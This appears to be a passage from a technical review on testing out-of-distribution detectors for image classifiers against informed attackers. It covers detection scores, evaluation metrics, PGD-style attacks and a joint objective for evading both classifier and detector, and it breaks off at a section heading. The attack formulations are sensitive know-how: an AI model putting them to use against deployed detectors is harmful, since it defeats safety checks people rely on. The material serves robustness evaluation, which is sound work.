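# Testing out-of-distribution detectors against an attacker who has the model and knows about the detector

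## How out-of-distribution detectors work and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. For example, an image classifier trained on photographs of ten kinds of object will eventually receive a photograph of an eleventh kind, or an image from a broken camera. Researchers call inputs from the same source as the training data in-distribution (ID) and all others OOD. A detector gives each input a numerical score and compares it with a threshold. It accepts inputs that score at or above the threshold and flags the rest for a person or another program to handle.

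Most research on out-of-distribution detectors assumes that strange inputs occur by accident, but some come from an attacker who wants a bad input accepted. The attacker may have a copy of the model, know what ordinary data look like and know that a detector is running. Tests designed for accidental inputs may reveal little about how well the detector works against such an attacker.

### Why classifiers are confident about unfamiliar inputs

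The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1,\dots,f_K$ into probabilities:

$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)}}$$

These probabilities add up to one whatever the input is. A classifier of handwritten digits cannot output "none of these", so it labels a photograph of a shoe as some digit. The exponential also turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. With two classes, a logit 5 points above the other gives a probability of 99.3%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average confidence of 91%. For pictures of letters in various typefaces, the average was 92%.

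The geometry of a network can also make it confident far from its training data. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A lemma in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) states that if an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $t$, then beyond some value of $t$ it stays in a single region, where the logits are $Vtx+a$ for a fixed matrix $V$ and vector $a$. Unless two classes tie, the gap between the top logit and the others grows in proportion to $t$, and the top probability goes to one. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko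 and Bitterwolf, 2018) accordingly found high confidence far from the data "almost always". The paper treats bounded inputs such as images separately. Because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, an image can't be scaled indefinitely, so the argument explains a tendency toward high confidence on images but doesn't prove it for any given one.

A side-band detector separately decides whether to accept an input, without changing the classifier's answer. Most are "post-hoc", meaning that engineers attach them to a finished model. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) says post-hoc detectors are practical because they require no retraining, don't reduce accuracy on normal inputs, and don't need OOD data beforehand.

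### Four kinds of score

In each of the four scores below, a higher value means a more normal-looking input.

Maximum softmax probability is the oldest and simplest. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed taking the classifier's confidence in its own top answer:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_i\,p(y=i\mid x)$$

A model's confidence can be used to detect OOD inputs even though it is misleadingly high on them. Detection depends only on the order of the scores, and confidence tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on inputs that the model classifies correctly.

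The energy score reads the logits before softmax has normalised them. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy $E$ and use its negative as the score:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x)=-E(x)=T\log\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a constant called the temperature, often 1. Subtracting 4 from each of the logits (9, 1, 0) gives (5, −3, −4). Softmax cancels this shift, so both sets give a top probability of 0.9995, but their energy scores are 9.0 and 5.0. Liu and colleagues show the same effect in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One CIFAR-10 image and one house-number photograph from another collection, SVHN, had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

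The other two scores go one step further back, to the penultimate layer. Its output is a long list of numbers, the features, which summarise the image before the last layer turns them into logits. Write $\phi(x)$ for this list. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean $\mu_c$ of the training features in each class $c$ and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

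$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\max_c\,-(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Unlike ordinary distance, this distance uses the matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ to give more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary less. Lee and colleagues also have a fuller version that computes such a score at many layers and takes a weighted sum. A small logistic regression learns the weights from validation examples.

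The Mahalanobis score rests on the assumption that each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of features. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test for that shape on real features, and the features failed it. Their alternative assumes no shape. It rescales every feature vector to length one, $z=\phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training example $z_{(k)}$:

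$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x)=-\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert$$

For CIFAR-10 they used $k=50$.

| Score | Part of the model it reads | What the detector stores |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Output probabilities | Threshold only |
| Energy | Logits | Threshold only |
| Mahalanobis distance | Penultimate features (or several layers) | Class means, shared covariance, threshold |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Penultimate features, rescaled to length one | Features of the training set, threshold |

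### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

Whoever deploys the detector usually sets the threshold from ID data alone, so that a chosen share of normal inputs, typically 95%, gets through. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes how to do this for the nearest-neighbour score. The deployer computes the $k$-th neighbour distance for each of $n$ reference examples, sorts the distances from small to large, and uses the one at position $n(1-\alpha)$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the tolerable share of false alarms. With 1,000 examples and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is the 950th distance. Sun and colleagues consider it an advantage that the calculation uses no OOD data. However, the procedure controls only the false alarms, and how many OOD inputs get through depends on which OOD inputs arrive.

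The two most common measures are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random ID input scores as more normal than a random OOD input, and it needs no threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. ID is the positive class here, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts.

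Suppose there are twenty ID inputs, of which fifteen score 8, four score 5 and one scores 2, and five OOD inputs, which score 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7. A threshold of 5 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID inputs, or 95%. It also accepts the OOD inputs that score 6 and 7, so FPR95 is two in five, or 40%. Pairing every ID input with every OOD input gives 100 pairs, and AUROC here is the fraction in which the ID input scores higher. The ID inputs at 8 score higher in all 75 of their pairs, those at 5 in 12 of 20, and the one at 2 in one of five. The total is 88 of 100 pairs, so AUROC is 0.88.

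A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a lower value means that it usually rates OOD inputs as more normal than ID ones. If an attacker alters the OOD inputs so that four of the five score 9 while the last stays at 1, ID inputs score higher in only 20 of the 100 comparisons. AUROC drops to 0.20 and FPR95 rises to 80%. Inverting the scores would give an AUROC of 0.80 on the altered inputs but 0.12 on the original ones, so it helps only a defender who knows in advance that every OOD input is an attack.

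The two measures can disagree. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN as the OOD data, Liu and colleagues found that the energy score did better than softmax on FPR95 (35.59% against 48.49%) but worse on AUROC (90.96% against 91.89%). The choice of OOD data matters far more than the choice of measure. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Sun and colleagues, the Mahalanobis detector, using the same model, accepted 9.24% of SVHN's house-number images as in-distribution and 83.50% of the scenes in Places365. Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in use, which Hendrycks and Gimpel point out for AUROC. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about fifty false alarms for every OOD input it catches, even if it catches them all.

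### Small changes made on purpose

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ added to an input to make a model give a wrong output. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, caps the size of this change. Image researchers usually measure size with the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A common budget is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A person will hardly notice a change this small.

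To find a harmful change, the attacker uses the gradient of the model's loss $J$, the quantity that training makes small when the label $y$ is right. The gradient gives the direction in which each pixel would raise the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full budget in its harmful direction, all in one step:

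$$x'=x+\epsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

If the loss were exactly linear around $x$, no other change within the budget could raise it more. Changing each pixel value by $\epsilon$ adds $\epsilon$ times the size of its gradient to the loss, and a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, so imperceptible changes add up to a large effect. In one of the 2014 experiments, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A softmax-based detector treats such high confidence as a sign that an input is normal.

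Real losses curve, though, and a direction that is right at the start may be wrong further on. FGSM's designers wanted speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes, and did not aim for the best possible attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big)$$

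The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. With a budget of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 can increase to at most 108, and it can change direction on the way if the gradient changes sign. PGD is considerably stronger than FGSM. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reports that, against a CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 8/255, FGSM succeeded 59.21% of the time and PGD 99.88%.

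The $J$ in the PGD rule doesn't have to be the classifier's loss. An attacker who can compute the gradient of a detector's score can use that score as $J$ and push it up or down. Lee and colleagues use a mild version of this for defence. Before scoring an input, their detector moves it one small gradient-sign step towards a higher score. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, this raised the share of OOD inputs caught from 54.51% to 92.26% at 95% ID acceptance, presumably because the step raises the scores of ID inputs more than those of OOD inputs. An attacker can take the same kind of step repeatedly, and only on inputs that the detector should flag.

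### Three kinds of input, and the one that benchmarks use

A test can therefore contain three kinds of input. The first is natural OOD inputs, such as an image of a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. The second is adversarially changed ID inputs, such as an image of a cat whose pixels an attacker has adjusted until the classifier labels it a truck. The third is OOD inputs changed to look normal, such as the same house number adjusted until its score passes the detector's threshold.

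Researchers disagree about what a detector should do with a cat image whose pixels have been slightly altered. Lorenz and colleagues want it flagged, because the classifier will misclassify it. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, want it accepted, because it still shows a cat, which is a known class. A detector that flagged every altered cat would get a perfect score on one test and zero on the other, so a figure for "robustness" means little unless the reader knows which inputs the testers attacked and which answer they counted as correct.

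The usual benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 contain only natural OOD inputs and some synthetic ones that no attacker has tuned, so they leave the question open. Lorenz and colleagues criticized OpenOOD, the standard software suite for comparing detectors, for this in 2024. Krumpl and colleagues used the same suite for a large comparison published in 2026. They tested 21 post-hoc detectors, including all four scores above, on 56 versions of one network design (ResNet-50), each trained by a different recipe on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Their eight OOD test sets range from objects that closely resemble the ImageNet classes, through textures and wildlife photographs, to handwritten digits and artificial images that imitate faults such as a failed sensor.

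Within those limits the study is demanding, and its results should worry anyone who relies on a single benchmark figure. The type of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of detector and training recipe for another 21%. Maximum softmax probability separated OOD inputs from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 90.72%, but from misclassified ID images with only 67.70%, so the score partly reflects how difficult an image is, not how novel. Some of the 56 networks had been adversarially trained on PGD-altered images, but the test images had no adversarial changes, so the study did not test the detectors under attack.

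## The threat model and the attack it calls for

Before attacking a detector, a tester has to state what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Security researchers call this a threat model. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) sets one out under those three headings to test programs that separate malicious PDF files from harmless ones. Its scheme applies to out-of-distribution detectors with few changes.

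The attacker has the classifier's weights, in-distribution data and knowledge of the detector, and chooses what to submit. They can't change the training data, the classifier or the detector, which rules out the training-time attacks that *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) calls poisoning.

### Three goals and how to score them

The attacker may want a misclassified input that the detector doesn't flag, such as an unflagged cat image that the classifier labels a truck. The joint success rate measures this as the share of attacked inputs that are both misclassified and unflagged. It differs from the detection rate that many papers report. Suppose an attack alters 100 images, the classifier gets 90 of them wrong, and the detector flags 81 of those 90. Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020), in *RAID*, count detections only among the altered images that the classifier gets wrong, and by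 that method the detector scores 90%. The joint success rate is 9%, because 9 of the 100 images are misclassified and unflagged. Both numbers are correct for the same test, so a reader has to know which one a paper reports.

An attack's joint success rate, the share of images on which it both fools the classifier and evades the detector, is more useful than a separate rate for each. If an attack fools the classifier on 60% of images and evades the detector on 60%, the joint rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how much the two sets overlap.

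A joint success rate also needs to come with a false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags every input reduces the attacker's success to zero but is useless. Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors of adversarial images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and asked researchers to report at least the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. Biggio and colleagues held false alarms at 0.5%. Papers on adversarial examples call a flagged attack a "true positive" and a flagged normal input a "false positive", whereas the false positives in FPR95 are OOD inputs that the detector accepts.

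An attacker may instead start with an OOD input and want the detector to accept it. No class is right for such an input, so any label is an error and the attacker only has to fool the detector. The right measure is FPR95 on the attacked OOD inputs, with the threshold still set on clean ID data. AUROC is a poor substitute unless the attack pushes each score as high as it can. Suppose an attack stops as soon as an input passes the threshold, and it brings every OOD input to a score just above the cut-off that 95% of ID inputs pass. The detector then accepts all the OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 100%. But a random ID input still scores higher than a random OOD input about 95% of the time, so AUROC is about 0.95, which most readers would take as a sign of a good detector.

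The attacker's remaining goal is to get a normal (ID) input flagged. An attacker who can do this at will can overwhelm the people who review flagged inputs, or block someone else's legitimate request. The attack's success rate is the share of attacked ID inputs that the detector flags at its usual threshold. Azizmalayeri and colleagues had this failure in mind when they wanted a detector to accept a slightly altered image of a cat.

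| Goal | Starting input | Success for the attacker | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden misclassification | ID input that the classifier gets right | Wrong class and no flag | Joint success rate at a stated false-alarm rate |
| Accepted OOD input | OOD input that the detector flags | No flag | Share of attacked OOD inputs accepted at the usual threshold |
| False alarm | ID input that the detector accepts | Flag | Share of attacked ID inputs flagged at the usual threshold |

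*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes integrity violations from availability breakdowns. An integrity violation makes a system produce the outputs an attacker wants, while an availability breakdown stops other people from using it reliably. Hidden misclassifications and accepted OOD inputs are integrity violations. Forced false alarms fit the definition of an availability breakdown, though the taxonomy's own examples are corrupted training data and inputs designed to waste a model's time and energy.

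An attacker seeking a hidden misclassification may accept any wrong class or insist on a particular one, which is harder. Carlini and Wagner tested only the harder case, so their success rates, if anything, understate those of an attacker who would accept any wrong class.

### What the attacker may change

For images, the attacker is usually limited by a budget on the size of the perturbation. In other fields, the limit comes from what the input has to do. A malicious PDF must still open and run its code, and adding an object to the file is easy, but removing one tends to corrupt it. Biggio and colleagues therefore let their attacker add keywords to a file but never delete any, and measured the size of the change by the number of additions. When the attacker wants a detector to accept a particular bad OOD input, the budget likewise serves to keep it the same input after the change.

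A tester can fix the budget and measure how often the attack succeeds, or let the attack run until it succeeds and measure how large a change it needed. Carlini and Wagner mostly measure the size of the change, using the average $L_2$ (straight-line) distance between the original and altered images. Biggio and colleagues fix the budget at many levels, from no added keywords to 50, and plot the results as a curve. Biggio and Roli recommend such curves because the classifier that is more accurate on clean data may be the weaker one once the attacker has a moderate budget.

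The limits on the attacker shouldn't include computing time, at least when the differences are small. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) counts two defences as equally robust if attacks on them succeed equally often, even if one attack takes a second and the other takes ten.

### What each piece of knowledge gives the attacker

Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge into the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. When a detector runs beside a classifier, the attacker needs some form of this knowledge about both.

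An attacker who has the classifier's weights can use gradients to work out how any output or internal feature responds to each pixel. The attacker can also exactly compute two of the standard detection scores, maximum softmax probability and the energy score, along with their gradients. For a detector that uses either score, the attacker lacks only the threshold.

The Mahalanobis score needs more. Its gradient with respect to the input is

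$$\nabla_x S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=-2\,D_\phi(x)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

where $c$ is the class with the nearest mean and the matrix $D_\phi(x)$ records how each feature changes with each pixel. The weights give the attacker $D_\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x)$. They don't give $\mu_c$ or $\Sigma$, which belong to the detector.

An attacker who lacks the defender's fitted statistics or stored features can approximate them with in-distribution data. The attacker runs their own in-distribution examples through their copy of the model, collects the features, and computes the class means and covariance as the defender did. For the nearest-neighbour score, they store the features and use them in place of the defender's. The estimates won't match exactly, but they will be close if the attacker has enough examples, because both sets come from the same source.

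The attacker can use the same data to estimate the threshold, by setting one just as the defender did. With 1,000 examples and a target of 95% acceptance, the estimated threshold will usually have a true acceptance rate between 93.6% and 96.4%. To be safe, the attacker can aim for a score somewhat better than the estimate.

Biggio and colleagues measured how little data an attacker may need, though their target was a classifier rather than an OOD detector. The attacker had 100 PDF files, a fifth of the number used to train the target, and the target's label for each. The attacker trained a substitute classifier on these files, attacked it, and submitted the resulting files to the target. These files evaded the target only slightly less often than files made with full knowledge of it. Suitable data are also seldom hard to identify. Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker who knows a network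 classifies animals also knows that its training data were pictures of those animals.

Knowing about the detector changes what the attacker optimises, though it gives them no new numbers. An unaware attacker looks for the change that best fools the classifier, and evades the detector only by luck, as when the attack happens to raise the confidence that a softmax-based detector uses. An aware attacker looks for a change that fools both the classifier and the detector. Eniser and colleagues point out that this attack depends on the detector, so a tester can't simply reuse a standard one, and testing takes more work. Their own experiments use six standard attacks, none of which takes the detector into account. Instead of testing an aware attack, they argue that their detector would be hard to target because it draws at random from a pool of classifiers for each input, and they consider it infeasible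 to tailor an attack to the whole pool.

### Levels of knowledge and their names

Carlini and Wagner sort attackers into three levels. A zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier but doesn't know that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method but doesn't have its trained parameters or the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters. Carlini and Wagner credit this scheme to Biggio and colleagues, but their paper defines only the limited and perfect levels.

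The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues uses common security terms for how much an attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including any defence. A black-box attacker has little or no inside knowledge but may be able to submit queries. A gray-box attacker falls anywhere in between. By these definitions, a perfect-knowledge attacker is white-box, while the limited-knowledge and zero-knowledge attackers are both gray-box, because each has the classifier's weights but not full knowledge of the system.

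Papers on detectors use terms for attackers inconsistently. When the attacker has the full classifier but doesn't know about the detector, *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) and *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) call the attacker black-box, and the latter also uses "limited knowledge". *DAFAR* (2021) and *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) use gray-box. Eniser and colleagues call the attack "static" and classify it as white-box, since the attacker can read the classifier's weights. Biggio and Roli reserve "zero-knowledge" for an attacker who can only query the model. A claim that a detector withstands white-box attacks may therefore come from a test in which no attack took the detector into account.

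### Which results imply which

An attacker can always ignore something they know. Everything that a zero-knowledge attacker can do is therefore open to a limited-knowledge attacker too, and everything that a limited-knowledge attacker can do is open to one with perfect knowledge. If $r$ is the success rate of the best possible attack at each level, with the same inputs, budget and false-alarm rate, then

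$$r_{\text{zero}}\le r_{\text{limited}}\le r_{\text{perfect}}$$

The success rate at one level thus sets a minimum for every level to its right. If a detector-unaware attack gets 70% of its inputs past the detector, a better-informed attacker can get at least 70% past it by running the same attack. Carlini and Wagner give the rule that a detector that fails the zero-knowledge test will also fail the other two.

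A low success rate at the zero-knowledge level does not imply a low rate at the other levels, because the inequality allows $r_{\text{zero}}=0$ and $r_{\text{perfect}}=1$ together. This is why Carlini and Wagner describe the zero-knowledge test as one that any defence should pass trivially. Passing it is not even partial evidence of security against an attacker who knows about the detector.

If the best possible attack with perfect knowledge rarely succeeds, no attack with less knowledge can succeed more often. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* makes this inference when it states that security against white-box attacks implies security against gray-box and black-box ones. But a tester only runs particular attacks, so the measured success rate is a lower bound on $r_{\text{perfect}}$, and possibly a very loose one. Biggio and Roli call a perfect-knowledge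 evaluation an upper bound on the damage an attacker can do, which holds only if the evaluation found the best attack.

The PDF experiments show how wide this gap can be. Biggio and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge and used plain gradient descent, and they found neural networks much harder to evade than support vector machines, an older type of classifier. The networks' scores were almost flat around most of the malicious files, so the attack had hardly any slope to follow and stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, the attack had a slope to follow and evaded the networks far more often. The first result had therefore measured a weakness of the attack. Researchers now call this problem gradient masking, and it can make a perfect-knowledge test as uninformative as one where the attacker doesn't know about the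 detector.

These implications suggest an order of testing. The tester first runs a strong attack that ignores the detector. If it succeeds, the detector has failed and the other levels need no testing. If it fails, the tester runs an attack that uses full knowledge of the detector. If that also fails, and the tester has good reason to think the attack was strong, no weaker attacker should succeed. Carlini and Wagner observe that the limited-knowledge test is interesting only when the first attack fails and the full-knowledge attack succeeds, because only then does it matter how much protection comes from keeping the detector's parameters secret.

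Even in the zero-knowledge case, where the attacker doesn't know about the detector, a weak attack can't show whether the detector works. Carlini and Wagner found that most detectors that catch FGSM fail against stronger attacks, so they recommend testing with an iterative attack instead.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

A detector should work even against an attacker who knows about it, although a defender might hope to keep it secret. This follows from a standard principle in security engineering, named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. It holds that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, and that only a small, replaceable secret, such as a cipher's key, should have to stay hidden. Relying on keeping the system's design secret is known as security through obscurity.

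*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies the principle to machine learning. It advises anyone testing a defence to assume that the attacker knows exactly how it works, and calls it unreasonable to rely on the algorithm staying secret even when the attacker has no access to the model's weights. A defence may still keep some information secret. If it draws fresh random numbers for each input, those numbers serve as the key, and the attacker knows their distribution but can't see them in advance.

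Randomness alone doesn't make a detector secure. An attacker who knows the distribution a random detector is drawn from can sample many versions of it and search for an input that fools most of them. Carlini and Wagner used this method to evade a detector based on randomly switching off parts of the network. An attacker can use the same method against the pool of detectors that Eniser and colleagues propose, so the size of the pool alone doesn't make the attack infeasible.

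Keeping the method secret would do little to protect an OOD detector. The common scores are public, and Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors from a single software suite. An attacker who knows that a detector is running but not which one has a short list of candidates and could try to fool several at once.

Researchers disagree about the minimum knowledge to grant an attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* asks for the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to submit queries, which allows the weights to stay secret. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) says that the designer of a defence must consider the strongest adversary, one with the parameters and the training data. Carlini and Wagner still evaded its detector later the same year. *DAFAR* tests mainly against an attacker who has the classifier but is unaware of the detector,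 on the grounds that confidentiality and software packaging make full details hard to obtain. This is a debatable claim about how likely an informed attacker is, and it doesn't bear on what happens when the attacker does know about the detector. In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues say that defences need testing against strong adaptive attacks, citing a history of published defences that looked good against weak adversaries and then failed against stronger ones.

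### The joint objective

The attack that this threat model calls for combines two losses. Let $L_{\text{cls}}$ be small when the classifier gives the wrong answer that the attacker wants, and let $L_{\text{det}}$ be small when the detector accepts the input. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; L_{\text{cls}}(x+\delta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{det}}(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon$$

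The number $\lambda$ sets the detector's weight in the sum, and $\lambda=0$ gives the detector-unaware attack. PGD can carry out the search by maximizing the negative of the whole sum instead of its usual loss $J$.

The formula also works for the attacker's other goals, with small changes. To get an OOD input accepted, the attacker drops $L_{\text{cls}}$, unless they also want a particular label. To cause a false alarm, they drop $L_{\text{cls}}$ and replace $L_{\text{det}}$ with a loss that is small when the detector flags the input.

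An early version of this objective is the one that Biggio and colleagues used on PDF files:

$$\min_{x}\;\hat g(x)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}$$

Here $\hat g$ is the attacker's estimate of the classifier's maliciousness score for the file, $x^0$ is the original file, and $d_{\max}$ is the budget. The sum runs over known harmless files $x_i$ and grows as $x$ gets closer to them, with $h$ controlling how quickly each file's influence fades with distance. Subtracting it rewards files that look ordinary. This was meant to keep the search away from regions with no data, where $\hat g$ is unreliable. Although there was no separate detector to evade, the term is almost the same as the one an attacker would use against a detector that measures how typical an input is.

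The weight $\lambda$ must be chosen carefully because the two losses can differ greatly in size. If $\lambda$ is too small, the detector's loss has little effect on the search, which produces misclassified inputs that the detector flags. If it is too large, the classifier's loss has little effect, and the search produces ordinary inputs that are still classified correctly. Biggio and colleagues chose $\lambda=500$ to bring their two terms to a similar scale. Even with this scaling, the extra term was essential against neural networks but hindered the search against linear classifiers, which the attack could already evade more directly. PGD uses only the sign of the combined gradient, so where the detector's gradient is larger than the classifier's and points the other way, the classifier's gradient has no effect on that pixel.

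The usual remedy is to search for $\lambda$ separately for each input. The attacker raises $\lambda$ if the best result is misclassified but flagged, and lowers it if the detector accepts the result but the classifier still labels it correctly. Carlini and Wagner use this kind of binary search to find the constant in their attacks, and warn that no constant will work well if a loss varies over several orders of magnitude. In that case the attacker has to rewrite the loss.

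### A worked example in two dimensions

A small numerical example illustrates this. Inputs are points $(x_1,x_2)$ from two classes with means $(-2,0)$ and $(2,0)$. Both classes have the covariance matrix $\text{diag}(1,\,0.01)$, so the standard deviation within each class is 1 along $x_1$ and 0.1 along $x_2$. The classifier computes a single logit, $x_1+3x_2$, and predicts the class with mean $(2,0)$ when the logit is positive. It labels about 97% of normal inputs correctly. The detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean and flags anything above 9.21, which produces false alarms on about 1% of normal inputs.

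The attacker starts at $(-2,0)$, where the logit is −2, and wants to reach the boundary, where the logit is zero. We measure the size of a change by its straight-line length. Moving by $(a,b)$ raises the logit by $a+3b$, which must equal 2. The shortest move that does this is $(0.2,\,0.6)$, which follows the logit's gradient, $(1,3)$, and has length 0.63.

That is the detector-unaware attack, and the detector catches it easily. The move along $x_2$ is only 0.6, but this is six standard deviations, so the squared distance is

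$$\frac{0.2^2}{1}+\frac{0.6^2}{0.01}=0.04+36\approx 36$$

The classifier relies heavily on $x_2$, a direction in which normal inputs hardly vary. An attack that follows the classifier's gradient therefore moves the input in the direction where the detector is most sensitive. A larger budget makes this attack easier to detect. With a budget of 1.3 spent in the same direction, the squared distance is 152. A tester who responded to the first result by increasing the unaware attack's budget would find the detector even more convincing.

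The detector-aware attacker adds a condition. They want the shortest change with $a+3b=2$ that also keeps the squared distance, $a^2+100b^2$, at or below 9.21. Substituting $a=2-3b$ into the distance and setting it equal to the threshold gives

$$109b^2-12b-5.21=0$$

The positive solution is $b\approx0.28$, so $a\approx1.16$. The change $(1.16,\,0.28)$ has length 1.19 and reaches the boundary exactly at the detector's threshold. An arbitrarily small further step produces a hidden misclassification.

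The detector therefore raises the budget required for a successful attack from 0.63 to 1.19, an increase of 88%. It protects this input completely at a budget of 1.0 but not at all at 1.3. A test that ran only the unaware attack from this input would show perfect detection at every budget large enough to fool the classifier.

The example also shows why the attacker needs to search over values of $\lambda$. Suppose the budget is 1.3 and the attacker uses the most obvious losses, which are the negative logit for $L_{\text{cls}}$ and the squared distance for $L_{\text{det}}$. The table gives the exact solution for six values of $\lambda$.

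| $\lambda$ | Best change | Logit | Squared distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.41, 1.23) | +2.11 | 152 | Misclassified, flagged |
| 0.01 | (0.88, 0.96) | +1.76 | 93 | Misclassified, flagged |
| 0.05 | (1.27, 0.28) | +0.11 | 9.5 | Misclassified, flagged |
| 0.055 | (1.27, 0.26) | +0.05 | 8.2 | Misclassified, accepted |
| 0.06 | (1.28, 0.24) | −0.01 | 7.2 | Correct class, accepted |
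| 1 | (0.50, 0.02) | −1.46 | 0.3 | Correct class, accepted |

The attack works only for $\lambda$ between about 0.051 and 0.059. A tester who left $\lambda$ at the natural default of 1 would see the attack fail despite full knowledge of the model and detector, and would conclude that the detector was secure. Binary search between 0 and 1 finds a working value on the seventh try.

The attacker can make the problem easier by setting $L_{\text{cls}}$ to zero whenever the logit is positive and $L_{\text{det}}$ to zero whenever the squared distance is below 9.21, so that going further lowers neither loss. In this example, both losses are zero wherever the attack succeeds, so the combined loss has its minimum there for any positive $\lambda$. A real network's losses curve in complicated ways and an attack takes a limited number of steps, so $\lambda$ still affects where the search ends up.

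With limited knowledge, this attacker needs only a slightly larger change to the input. Suppose they estimate the standard deviation along $x_2$ as 0.11 instead of 0.1, a typical error with about fifty examples. If they aim exactly for the threshold, they go slightly too far along $x_2$, reach a true squared distance of 10.9, and get caught. If they aim for 5.99, the value that corresponds to 5% false alarms, they reach the boundary at a true squared distance of 6.9 and the detector accepts the input. This change has length 1.34, compared with 1.19 for an attacker with perfect knowledge.

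The same detector gives very different protection against the attacker's other goals. To force a false alarm from $(-2,0)$, an attacker only has to move the input a little over 0.30 along $x_2$, half the length of the unaware attack, and the classifier's answer stays correct. To get an OOD input at $(-2,1)$ accepted, they move it 0.70 back towards the mean. Lowering the threshold to 5.99 increases the distance needed for a hidden misclassification from 1.19 to 1.41, but reduces the distance needed for a forced false alarm from 0.30 to 0.24. At that threshold, the detector also flags about 5% of normal inputs with no attacker present.

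## Tests with attacks that ignore the detector

The simplest way to test a detector under attack is to attack only the classifier and measure how well the detector separates the altered images from clean ones. In the two-dimensional example above, giving this kind of attack a larger budget made it easier to detect. On real networks, the result depends heavily on the combination of attack and detector, and the same detector can look nearly perfect against one attack and useless against another.

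### Sixteen detectors and four attacks

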